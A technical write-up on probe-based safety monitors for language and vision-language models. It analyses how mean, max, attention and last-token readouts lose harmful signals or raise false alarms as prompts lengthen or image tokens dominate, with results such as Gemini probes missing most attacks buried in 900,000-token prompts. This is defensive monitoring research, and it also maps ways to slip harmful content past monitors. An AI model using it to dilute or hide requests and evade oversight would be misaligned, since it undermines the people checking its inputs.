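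Two control experiments in English tested how much the previous token contributes. Replacing it with a second copy of the current token lowered the score by at most 0.008, while shuffling the previous-token activations along the answer lowered it by 0.049. Schwartz concludes that the previous token helps, but the first control shows that it helps very little, and the larger loss in the second may only mean that mismatched activations disrupt the classifier. A small benefit is to be expected, since causal attention already lets the current token draw on the one before it. Schwartz also trained each configuration only once, and other changes moved the scores for single languages by up to 0.023.

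The complete system is more than a probe because it also fine-tunes the model. With extra synthetic training data and a separate program that reads text in the image, it scored 0.467 on the validation data. On the hidden test, a version of the small detector scored 0.454. A model with 397 billion parameters, prompted to list the hallucinations without any training, scored 0.355, and combining the two gave about 0.485. The official entry ranked sixth to eighth in each language, out of 21 to 28 teams.

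Because the second model reads a finished answer, the method also works when the activations of the VLM that wrote the answer are unavailable. But it needs an extra pass through the second model, and its results do not show how well a probe would do on the original VLM's activations.

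## How sequence length changes the comparison

Most of the comparisons so far used texts of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, but some models accept a million. As texts get longer, averaging over tokens misses more attacks, because a short harmful passage makes up less of the text. Taking the maximum instead raises more false alarms, because more harmless tokens have a chance to score high.

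Three simple calculations show how fast this happens:

| Tokens in the text | Mean score with 20 harmful tokens | Chance of a false alarm from a maximum | Lead that one token needs for half the attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | −0.90 | 1.0% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 9.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | −0.999 | 63% | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.9999 | 99.995% | 13.8 |

In the second column, harmful tokens score +4 and all others −1, so a harmless text has a mean of −1. In the third, each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the rest. The last column shows how far one token's relevance must exceed that of the others, which are all equal, under attention pooling.

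### Averages lose the signal

With n tokens, the mean of the harmful text is −1 + 100/n, which exceeds the mean of a harmless text by 100/n. A developer could lower the threshold for long texts, but this works only if the means of harmless texts vary by less than 100/n. Averaging over more tokens reduces this variation, but at best in proportion to 1/√n, while the gap between harmful and harmless texts shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

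Suppose each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer resets the threshold at each length to allow 1% false alarms. The mean then catches 80% of the harmful texts at 1,000 tokens, 9% at 10,000, and 1.3% at a million, which is barely above the false alarm rate. Correlated noise would make these results worse.

Longer text weakens mean pooling only when the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of it. If the harmful content grows in proportion to the text, the mean stays the same and becomes less noisy. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) detected hallucinations in text by keeping the highest value of each learned feature over all tokens. On long answers, this method beat mean pooling in some tests but only tied with it in others. This may be partly because a long answer can contain many false statements, so the evidence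 is not necessarily sparser than in a short one.

Dilution can also slow a probe's learning. Fujikawa and Sato compare the gradients that max and mean pooling produce for the same example and probe weights. The gradient determines how far a training step changes the weights. If every feature is active on only 5% of tokens, and the token where it peaks also has the largest activation among them, their theorem implies that the squared length of the gradient is at least 400 times as large with max pooling. This result covers a single step on a single example, so it does not show that max pooling will produce a better finished probe.

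Length can even change a result when the content carries no information at all. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, start from the fact that a language model's activations tend to share a common component. Averaging keeps this component and shrinks the rest, so the averages of long texts point in more similar directions. For averages over m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

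1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ measures the strength of the noise relative to the common component. With the settings of their simulation, which used random vectors, ρ is about 41. The formula then gives a similarity of 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens and 0.96 for two texts of 1,000. This matters for detectors that compare averages by cosine similarity or rescale them to the same length. An ordinary linear probe is less exposed, since a longer text narrows the spread of its scores without moving their expected value.

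*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives an example in which averaging changed a probe's decisions, because it amounted to dividing by the length of the text. Without that division, the share of short claims that one type of probe classified as true fell from 66% to 55%.

### Maxima need a higher threshold

If each token independently has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But neighbouring tokens are not independent. Their activations share much of the same context, so high scores tend to come in runs.

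Correlation between neighbouring tokens slows the rise in the chance of a false alarm as sequences get longer, but doesn't stop it. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, with the same overall rate per token, there are a tenth as many separate events. The chance of a false alarm at 100,000 tokens then falls from 63% to about 10%, but it reaches 63% at a million tokens.

Correlation across a whole text can limit the false positive rate. If only 5% of harmless texts contain anything that can trigger the probe, such as a security manual, the rate cannot exceed 5% at any length. But longer texts may cover more subjects, which would make them more likely to contain such material.

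Raising the threshold helps a maximum much more than lowering it helps an average. If the noise is the same as before and scores are normally distributed, a 1% false positive rate requires a threshold 4.3 standard deviations above the harmless average at 1,000 tokens, and 5.6 at a million. The scores of the 20 harmful tokens vary around a point 5 standard deviations above that average, so at a million tokens at least one of them would still cross the threshold 99.8% of the time. Real scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution. The threshold would then have to rise much further, and the probe would miss more attacks.

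Some search engines also take a maximum over tokens. They represent each document by many vectors and score it by the best match for each word of the query. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) found that one such model wrongly retrieved passages much longer than the relevant ones. A model with a single vector per passage retrieved passages closer to the relevant length. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that the maximum caused the bias toward long passages.

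### Attention weights spread out

If one token's relevance exceeds that of the n − 1 others by Δ, its attention weight is

exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n − 1)

Setting this weight to one half gives Δ = ln(n − 1). A lead of 6.9 is enough for half the weight at 1,000 tokens, but the same lead gives only 0.1% at a million tokens. At that length, half the weight requires a lead of 13.8 if there is one relevant token, or 10.8 each if 20 relevant tokens share it.

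*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the relevances in softmax attention stay within fixed limits, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. Training an attention probe only on short texts does not require it to learn the larger gaps in relevance between tokens that are needed for long texts.

*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026) measured this decline in a model component that used a softmax to divide capacity among tokens. The relevant tokens received 99.2% of it at a length of 128, 67.3% at 8,192 and 6.6% at 262,144. With a fixed lead chosen to match the first figure, the simple formula predicts about 66% and 6% for the other two, close to the measured values. Accuracy on the test task fell from 98.3% to 3.5%. In another design, accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 76.3% even though the relevant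 share fell from 96.2% to 1.4%, so a small share can still be useful if the model can distinguish it from the rest.

One remedy is to make the softmax sharper as the text grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies all relevances by s · ln n, where s is a tuned constant. A lead of Δ then becomes sΔ ln n, which grows as fast as the required lead. In a probe, each new token would change n and therefore the weights of all earlier tokens, so the probe could no longer update its score from two running sums.

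Another option is to replace the softmax with a function that can give a token zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of such functions. In one, a token that scores 1 higher than every other token gets all the weight, however long the sequence is. Both papers study attention inside language models, and a probe would also have to learn which tokens it can safely ignore.

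Windowed attention avoids the problem by keeping n constant. In a window of 10 tokens, one token's attention score needs to be only 2.2 higher than the others to get half the weight, regardless of text length. But the probe takes the maximum over all windows, so longer texts create more chances for a false alarm.

### The last token relies on the model's own attention

A last-token readout does no pooling, so harmless tokens cannot dilute its score directly. But information about the harmful passage has to reach the last token through the model's attention layers, which also use a softmax.

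Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested how well this works in guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They hid short harmful samples in harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. As a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful sample, so that the text grew without any dilution. These are the average shares of harmful texts that the guard models detected:

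| Text around the harmful sample | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the sample | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Dilution therefore lowered detection more than length alone did, though length had some effect too. The control is imperfect because a text that repeats one request a hundred times is unlike a guard model's normal input. Detection also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text, dropping by 33 to 41 points with conversations, code or Chinese text.

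In six of the guard models, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the last token to the harmful sample. It fell by a factor of 3 to 5 while the text grew 128-fold, so the models' attention offset most of the dilution, but not enough to keep detection stable. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when the models saw only the harmful sample. It fell to 24.0% when they saw an equal amount of random filler instead, so the gain came from keeping the harmful sample, not just from shortening the text.

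Splitting the text into short segments and flagging it if any segment looked unsafe also helped. Between the shortest and longest texts, the F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without splitting but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it. The team chose the segment length separately for each text length and could choose not to split. Splitting resembles a windowed maximum, except that the model reads each segment without the surrounding text, and the separate readings require more computation.

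These guard models read only text and give their own verdict. A separate probe at the last token might recover information that the verdict does not use, so the results show a risk for last-token probes but not how large it is.

### Gemini prompts with 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest direct test of probes on long inputs. They tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit. The training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

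The long harmless prompts were ordinary coding requests from the short test set, with related public code added before or after them. The long attacks had a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the final code repository. Both kinds of long prompt contained a lot of code, so a probe could not separate them by length alone. The harmful requests differed from those in the short test, which makes the comparison between short and long attacks less exact.

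They set each threshold on short prompts, by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. These are the results in the fourth version of the paper:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
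| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Windowed attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |

The two averaging probes missed most long attacks and flagged even fewer harmless prompts than before, as the calculations predict. The MultiMax probes caught nearly every long attack but raised many more false alarms. A MultiMax probe with more heads has more maxima that can be misleadingly high, which may be why the version with 20 heads flagged most harmless prompts.

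The first MultiMax probe would have produced even more false alarms if each token had triggered it independently. If the short harmless prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is probably far too high, their 0.3% false-alarm rate would imply a rate of about 24% at 900,000 tokens. The observed rate was 7.76%. High scores may cluster in neighboring tokens, or the added code may be less likely to trigger the probe than the requests are.

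The paper says that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false alarms, but in its own table the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.88% of the long attacks. When an appendix repeats the test with errors weighted differently, the probe again raises no false alarms and misses 92.21% of attacks. These figures fit the paper's later explanation that MultiMax prevents dilution when the harmful content is a small part of a long text.

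Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, so its design can handle such lengths when it is trained on suitable examples. But this training took 22 times the computing resources. At about 10 kilobytes per token, the activations for a single prompt of this length would take up about 9 gigabytes. The full set of long-prompt activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training.

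Windowed attention came close to the same result without any long training examples. It also missed fewer long attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6.06% when prompted as a classifier. Flash raised fewer false alarms, however (0.7%). The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%, so long attacks can be difficult for language models as well as probes.

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Its weights were trained only on short prompts, as they report, but the search used errors on some long prompts to choose between designs. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a design can generalise to untested lengths.

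### How firm the Gemini ranking is

The error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues simulated retraining each probe with another 100 random seeds and again keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Windowed attention beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of these simulations, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design in only 51%. These comparisons use the overall error on all the tests, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the difference on long prompts.

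The probes' error bars leave out the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of test prompts. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, in which MultiMax missed one attack and windowed attention missed seven. The 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates extend up to about 2.4% and 6%, and they overlap. The figures for the attention probe trained on long prompts don't fit the same number of attacks or harmless prompts. It was probably tested on a different sample, so its small differences from windowed attention are weak evidence that either probe is better.

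The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. The appendix's second weighting counts missed attacks less heavily, which favours higher thresholds. Under that weighting, MultiMax missed 3.90% of long attacks and flagged 3.33% of long harmless prompts. Windowed attention, under the original weighting, missed 3.03% and flagged 1.23%. This suggests that windowed attention's advantage over MultiMax is not just a different balance between the two errors, although the change in weighting may also have changed which seeds were selected.

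The main uncertainty about the averaging probes is whether they lost the signal or only needed a lower threshold. Both flagged so few long harmless prompts that there was room to lower the threshold. The results at two thresholds do not show how many attacks the probes would have caught at a fixed false-alarm rate on long prompts, such as 1%.

### Images and video

All these tests used only text. The calculations depend on the number of tokens and their scores, so they also apply to image tokens. However, images add length in several ways that affect the readouts differently.

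Adding unrelated images dilutes a harmful request much as adding code does. Ten images at Gemma 4's maximum of 1,120 tokens each add 11,200 tokens to a prompt. An hour of video, sampled once a second at 70 tokens per frame, would add 252,000.

Raising the resolution of one image from 70 to 1,120 tokens gives 16 times as many image tokens per text token, but a weapon that fills a tenth of the picture still fills about a tenth of the image tokens. If the token scores stay similar, averaging them over the image keeps the signal. Taking the maximum gives 16 times as many chances for a false alarm, though the number of independent chances probably grows by less, because neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object.

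Successive video frames are often nearly identical, so averaging over them reduces noise less than the number of tokens suggests. Extra frames also tend to repeat an existing false alarm rather than add a new one. Requiring a high score over many consecutive tokens therefore gives little protection against false alarms when those tokens all show the same misleading object. Averaging can still dilute a short harmful scene in a long video as easily as a short harmful passage in a long text.

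The size of length effects depends on the model. With averaging, length explained less than 1% of the variation in similarity in Mitra and Kumar's test on CLIP, compared with 52–75% in their tests on code models. But they varied only the length of the captions and used the same random-noise image throughout, so the CLIP result provides little evidence about how more image tokens would affect a probe.

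### An experiment to separate the causes

A decisive test would keep the content fixed and vary the length of the text around it. For example, it could place harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects in the same filler, at lengths from 1,000 to a million tokens. Chen and colleagues come closest, with five positions and eight lengths, but they tested the verdicts of guard models instead of comparing probes.

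For a VLM, researchers would need to lengthen the input separately by adding text, unrelated images or video frames, and by raising image resolution. They would train one version of every probe on the same short examples and another on examples of all lengths. Comparing the two versions would show which readouts generalise to longer inputs and which need longer inputs in their training data.

At each length, the test would use both the original threshold and a new one that allows 1% false alarms. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point would require about 1,500 harmless prompts per length, separate from those used to set the threshold. If the new threshold restored detection, the probe's scores would only have shifted. Otherwise, either the readout or the model would have lost the signal.

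Testing filler both before and after the request would help separate the effect of pooling from a change in how the model represents the request. With causal attention, filler after the request cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, so if a probe on averaged activations misses the request, the pooling is the cause. Filler before the request can also change how the model represents it, so a further drop in detection there would suggest that this representation has changed.

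## What happens when image tokens outnumber text tokens

When a prompt includes an image, most of its tokens usually come from the image. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that image tokens made up about 78% of the total in a set of questions about chest X-rays (CheXpert) and 93% in a set of photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz). They limited images to 512 pixels on the longer side, so larger images could raise the share. Yet models often rely on the text more than one would expect from its share of the tokens.

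Mean pooling weights every token equally, so when image tokens outnumber text tokens, they can swamp a signal in the text. A last-token readout depends on how much image information the model carries to the last token, which may be too little to detect harm in the image.

### How the image share changes an average

Let f be the share of image tokens in the span, s_I their average score and s_T the average score of the text tokens. Mean pooling then gives

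score = f · s_I + (1 − f) · s_T + b

When 93% of the tokens are image tokens, raising the average text score by 1.0 raises the pooled score by only 0.07. Lowering the threshold to compensate helps only if the image tokens' contribution to the pooled score varies little between harmless prompts. The table assumes that harm raises the average text score by 1.0, and that the average text and image scores vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

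| Image share of tokens | Effect of the harm on the pooled score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 78% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 93% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.52 |

A trained probe may do better than this, because training can find a direction along which the image tokens hardly vary, but such a probe would miss harm that shows up only in the image tokens. Mean pooling helps when the image tokens carry the signal. If they make up 93% of the tokens, a shift of 1.0 in their average score raises the pooled score by 0.93.

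The image share also rises with resolution. With 64 text tokens, going from 256 to 1,024 image tokens raises the share from 80% to 94%, even though the picture and the question stay the same. Suppose the image tokens in a harmless prompt average −2 and the text tokens average +1. The pooled score is −1.40 at the lower resolution and −1.82 at the higher one. A harmful question that raises the text average by 1.0 scores −1.20 at the lower resolution, so a threshold of −1.30 catches it. At the higher resolution it scores −1.76, and the monitor misses it. If image tokens scored higher than text tokens, raising the resolution would cause false alarms instead.

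The image share changes during the response too, if the span includes it. After 500 harmless response tokens that also average +1, the high-resolution prompt's image share has fallen to 64% and its score has risen from −1.82 to −0.93, so the length of the response would cause the monitor to raise an alarm.

These shifts occur whenever image and text tokens have different average scores. Their activations do differ. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that removes the tokens whose activations lie furthest from those of a written safety instruction, and it selects them separately for images and text because the two lie at different distances from the instruction. A probe avoids the problem only if its direction w happens to be orthogonal to the difference between the average image and text activations.

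### The lead that text needs under attention pooling

An attention probe can give text tokens more weight, but they have to make up for their smaller number. If all image tokens have one relevance and all text tokens another, the two groups get equal total weight when the text's relevance is higher by

ln(number of image tokens / number of text tokens)

When 93% of the tokens are image tokens, a probe with softmax attention pooling gives text half the total weight if each text token scores ln(93/7), or about 2.6, higher than each image token. The probe can learn this gap in training if the activations distinguish image tokens from text tokens.

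But a learned lead suits only one ratio of image to text tokens. In the resolution example, text needs a lead of 1.4 to get half the weight with 256 image tokens, and a lead of 2.8 with 1,024. A probe that learned a lead of 1.4 at the lower resolution would give text only 20% of the weight at the higher one.

With several heads, the probe can learn a more stable solution. A head that gives text a lead of 10 keeps 99.9% of its weight on the text at either resolution, and another head can do the same for the image. Training may not find this solution if every training image has about the same number of tokens, because smaller leads will then fit the data just as well.

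Max pooling takes the highest token score, so a large share of image tokens does not dilute it. But if each image token is as likely as each text token to trigger a false alarm, 93% of the false alarms will come from the image. A single threshold would then have to be high enough to limit false alarms from image tokens, and it would miss harmful text as a result. Using separate thresholds for image and text tokens avoids this problem.

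### How models divide their attention

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured how much attention models give to text and to other inputs. While a model generated its answer, they recorded the attention from each output token to every input token. They averaged this attention over all heads in the first two, middle two or last two layers, and rescaled it to add up to 1 over the input. Their main index is the average attention per text token divided by the average per image token, so a value above 1 means that text tokens get more attention on average.

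| Model and input | Image or video share of tokens | Share of attention, first two layers | Share of attention, last two layers | Index, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 97% | 95% | 54% | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 83% | 83% | 28% | 15.6 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 99% | 89% | 51% | 157.5 |

The Qwen prompts averaged 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens. In the first layers, attention was split roughly in proportion to these counts. In the last two layers, the text received 46% of the attention, about 14 times its share of the tokens.

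The index makes the imbalance look larger than it is. Qwen scored 33, yet the image still got more than half of the attention. An even split of attention between image and text would give an index of about 30, the number of image tokens per text token. Some values are also doubtful. For Kimi-VL, another VLM, the paper reports 28.4 in the last layers, but the per-token averages in its appendix imply about 2.8.

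Wu and colleagues also repeated the non-text tokens. Repeating the audio tokens ten times raised the index in an audio model from 1.16 to 8.70, which they attribute to attention spreading over redundant tokens. The index can rise even if each head still divides its attention between text and audio as before. Suppose some heads attend only to text and others only to audio. Extra audio tokens spread the audio heads' attention over more tokens and leave the text heads' attention unchanged, so the average attention per audio token falls.

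Attention is also an uncertain guide to what a model relies on. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B by the index and tested the model with and without the images. Without them, accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on the fifth of questions with the highest index and rose from 15% to 20% on the lowest fifth. They conclude that the model attends least to images on the questions that most depend on them. But the result also shows that a model can depend heavily on an image whose tokens each get little attention. The evidence is weak because the groups seem small. The accuracies are all multiples of five points, which suggests perhaps 20 questions per group.

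Another test on the same model removed 90% of the image tokens. Accuracy stayed at about 33% when the remaining tokens were those the vision encoder attended to most, and fell to 30% when they were chosen at random. The index fell from 15.6 to about 3.5 in both cases, so it did not reflect the loss of useful image content with random selection.

When the question follows the image, question tokens can already hold the image's content, as the blocking experiments by Abhinandan and colleagues suggested. Late layers can therefore use the image by attending to text, which makes attention weights a poor basis for setting a probe's weights. In the Qwen prompts, mean pooling would give the text 3% of the weight and the last layers gave it 46% of their attention, but the best weight for a monitor depends on where the harm shows up.

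### Four ways to limit the effect of token counts

One remedy is to average each modality separately. The developer then replaces the image share f with a weight α that does not depend on the counts:

score = α · s_I + (1 − α) · s_T + b

Setting α to 0.5 gives image and text equal weight. Alternatively, the developer can concatenate the two average activations and train one linear probe on the result. This doubles the number of weights but lets the probe use a different direction for each modality. Prompts without an image need a substitute for the missing average, such as the average over all training images, and the training data should include some of these prompts.

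A similar correction works for attention pooling. If we subtract the logarithm of the number of image tokens from each image token's relevance, and the logarithm of the number of text tokens from each text token's relevance, both modalities get equal total weight when their relevances are equal. The probe can still update its score as the model writes if it keeps separate running sums for image and text.

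Image and text tokens can also have separate probes, each with its own weights, pooling rule and threshold. A monitor could take the maximum image probe score over the patches and the mean text probe score over the question, then flag the prompt if either result exceeds its probe's threshold. If each probe has a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate could reach 2%. When the image comes before the question, the image probe cannot take the question into account, so the text probe has to detect harmful combinations of the two.

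A mask leaves the image tokens out of the average. The average can still contain information about the image, because question tokens that come after the image can draw on it. When the question comes first, the mask removes most of this information, because among the remaining tokens only the few after the image can contain any.

Resolution-matched training keeps ordinary mean pooling but trains the probe on the range of token counts the monitor will process in use. Developers can fix the number of tokens per image, or include each training image at several resolutions with the same label. The second method penalises a probe whose score changes with resolution. Neither method strengthens a weak text signal, because neither increases the text's share of the mean.

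The table applies four rules to the harmless prompt from the resolution example, with its image average of −2 and text average of +1:

| Rule | Score with 256 image tokens | Score with 1,024 image tokens | Effect of raising the text average by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | −1.40 | −1.82 | 0.20, then 0.06 |
| Attention with a text lead of 1.4 | −0.50 | −1.40 | 0.50, then 0.20 |
| Separate averages, equal weights | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 at both |
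| Text tokens only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 at both |

The example assumes that resolution doesn't change the average scores. In a real model, a sharper image may reveal text or small objects, which can change the activations.

There is no direct evidence for these remedies in VLM probes. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the last token beat the average over all tokens. Image tokens diluting that average may partly explain the result, but confirming this would require testing an average over the text tokens alone. A fair test would compare every rule on the same activations and include cases where the harm is in the text, in the image, or only in the combination of the two.

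### What separate averages leave unsolved

Averaging image and text tokens separately removes the imbalance between modalities, but it still dilutes the signal from a small object in a large image. In their SafePTR experiments, Chen and colleagues marked tokens as harmful if their distance from the safety instruction exceeded a threshold. These tokens made up 0.56% to 1.66% of the input, depending on the model and the set of attacks. If harmful content raises the score of 1% of image tokens by 1.0, the image average rises by only 0.01.

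The exact percentages depend on the threshold, and not all the marked tokens are harmful in the ordinary sense. In one example, they covered armed figures and smoke, but also parts of the background. The defence removes the 10% of tokens furthest from the instruction, many more than the analysis marked. There is therefore reason to design monitors for small objects to treat text and image tokens separately and take a maximum or use a window over image patches.

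A few tokens with extremely large activations could also distort an average. If one image token among 1,000 scores 300, it adds 0.3 to the mean. When 93% of the tokens are image tokens, that is more than four times the effect of a 1.0 shift in the average text-token score. The threshold can absorb this if every prompt contains the same outlier, but not if the number of outliers varies with the picture or its resolution.

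Chen and colleagues suggest that some of their marked tokens may be attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. But the researchers measured the direction of activations and not their size, so their results do not show whether outliers distort averages in VLMs. A developer can check by comparing the ordinary mean of the token scores with a mean that caps each token's score.

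### Why rebalancing changed little in an attribution study

The best evidence against worrying about token counts comes from training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's output. Yao and colleagues divide this influence among features found by a sparse autoencoder and sum the contributions from all token positions. Because the many image tokens could bias this sum, they tested for that bias.

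In one test on 60 VizWiz examples, scaling the total image and text contributions to the same length before combining them barely changed the ranking of training examples. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.994 with the original, and the top-ranked training example stayed the same in all 60 cases.

Another experiment gave the modalities equal weight when estimating the curvature of the loss, which the method uses to predict how training on an example would change the model. This made attribution worse. Removing the 200 features that the method ranked highest reduced caption quality by 91.3% with the original weights and 77.8% with equal weights, so the balanced version had found less important features.

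When Yao and colleagues removed the image from the input, almost all of the eight top-ranked training examples changed, so the rankings did depend on the images. They attribute the weak effect of rebalancing to overlap between the modalities. Image and text tokens activated many of the same features in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity of 0.73 between the two profiles, so changing their balance barely changed the direction of the sum.

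This result may not carry over to probes, because attribution weights each token by how strongly it affects the calculation, while mean pooling weights every token equally. The combined contribution had a reported cosine similarity of 0.944 with its text part and 0.916 with its image part. This implies that the text contributed slightly more than the image despite having far fewer tokens, and suggests that the imbalance had largely disappeared before any correction.

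Yao and colleagues also trained their autoencoder to align phrases with matching image regions, and penalised features that responded mainly to one modality. A probe reads ordinary activations, which haven't been shaped by this training and may overlap less across modalities.

The two tasks also use scores differently. Attribution ranks training examples for one output, so a change that affects all their scores in the same way leaves the ranking intact. A monitor compares each prompt's score with a fixed threshold, and the prompts may range from plain text to several large images. The study is a good reason to test rebalancing before adopting it, since equal weights can discard useful information, but it does not show that a mean-pooled probe will stay accurate when the share of image tokens changes.

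### Whether the last token avoids the problem

Pooling cannot dilute a last-token readout, but three studies suggest that the last token carries a weaker signal when the harm is in the image than when it is in the text.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, compared activations at the final prompt token in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They formed 100 pairs of harmless prompts and 100 mixed pairs, each with one harmless and one harmful prompt, and calculated the cosine similarity within each pair at every layer. With text alone, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs from about layer 9, and the gap peaked near layer 20. When the images were harmful but the wording was harmless, they found no significant gap in those layers.

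This cosine similarity comparison could miss a signal that a probe would detect. If harmful content shifts an activation by a tenth of its length, perpendicular to its original direction, the cosine similarity falls only from 1 to 0.995. A linear probe could separate harmful from harmless inputs perfectly if activations otherwise varied little in the direction of the shift.

A second experiment suggests that the model does represent the harm somewhere. Li and colleagues trained 300 artificial text tokens and inserted them between the image and the question. The model's refusal rate on harmful image prompts rose from 25% to 82%, while wrongful refusals stayed at or below 0.5%. Tokens placed after the image cannot change how the model encodes it, so that encoding probably already contained the information needed to refuse. A probe on image tokens might therefore detect harm that a last-token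 probe misses, although Li and colleagues did not train one.

In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted last-token activations from Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL for 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Some harmful prompts made the request in text with a blank image, while others moved the harmful content into a generated picture. Both kinds were visibly separate from the harmless prompts, but the ones with harmful pictures lay closer to the harmless prompts.

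Zeng and colleagues' t-SNE plots are weak evidence about distance, because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups when it reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The harmless and harmful prompts also came from different datasets. Still, the separation in both models suggests that a last-token probe could detect some image-borne harm.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose text is innocuous on its own but unsafe when combined with the image. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text and to 53.3% of requests where the harm came from the image. They also compared pairs of prompts with the same unsafe image and the same intent, one worded explicitly and one innocuously. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions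 were similar in general meaning but far apart along a direction associated with refusal.

A model can show a weak refusal signal even when it has detected the danger in an image. Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model appeared to overlook the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, it responded to that part, for instance by identifying a firearm, but did not treat the request as a safety matter. A probe trained to predict refusal would probably miss many of those cases, but one trained on content labels might catch them.

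Their attention figures are harder to interpret. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, and harmful image tokens received 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. The two percentages have different denominators, and a dangerous object may cover a small part of the picture. If it occupied 1% of the image tokens, 2.98% of the attention would be about three times its share of the tokens.

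The best layer for a last-token probe may also depend on whether the evidence is in text or in an image. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models several worked examples with images, followed by a new question. In the middle layers, the last token attended almost not at all to the relevant regions of the example images, and its attention to them rose only in later layers. This result may not carry over to harm probes, because information can also reach the last token through other tokens and the task did not involve harm. Still, a middle layer chosen on text prompts may be too early for details in an image, so developers should include examples with harmful content in the image when choosing the layer.

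### How much the image adds, and whether text training transfers

Fang and colleagues ran a text-only control that roughly shows how much a last-token detector gains from the image. Their detector reached an AUROC of 91.95% with the full prompts and 79.65% with text alone, so text accounts for about 70% of the margin over chance. The remaining 12 points suggest that useful information from the image reaches the last token. Some of that information may concern the image's source rather than its harmfulness, because the harmless test prompts all came from one dataset and some of the harmful ones came from another.

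The average also doesn't show differences between kinds of harm, since a detector could reach such a score by catching nearly all harmful wording but only some harmful images. Developers therefore need separate results for harm from the text, the image and the combination of the two, each at the threshold they will use.

Labelled text is easier to collect than labelled image prompts, so a developer might train a probe on harmful text and hope that it also works on images. Xiao and colleagues provide indirect evidence that this could work. They took the average activation for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image prompts that it answered. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it more likely to refuse the risky image prompts. At some layers just before those most involved in refusal, such as layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect was much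 larger on risky image prompts than on harmless ones.

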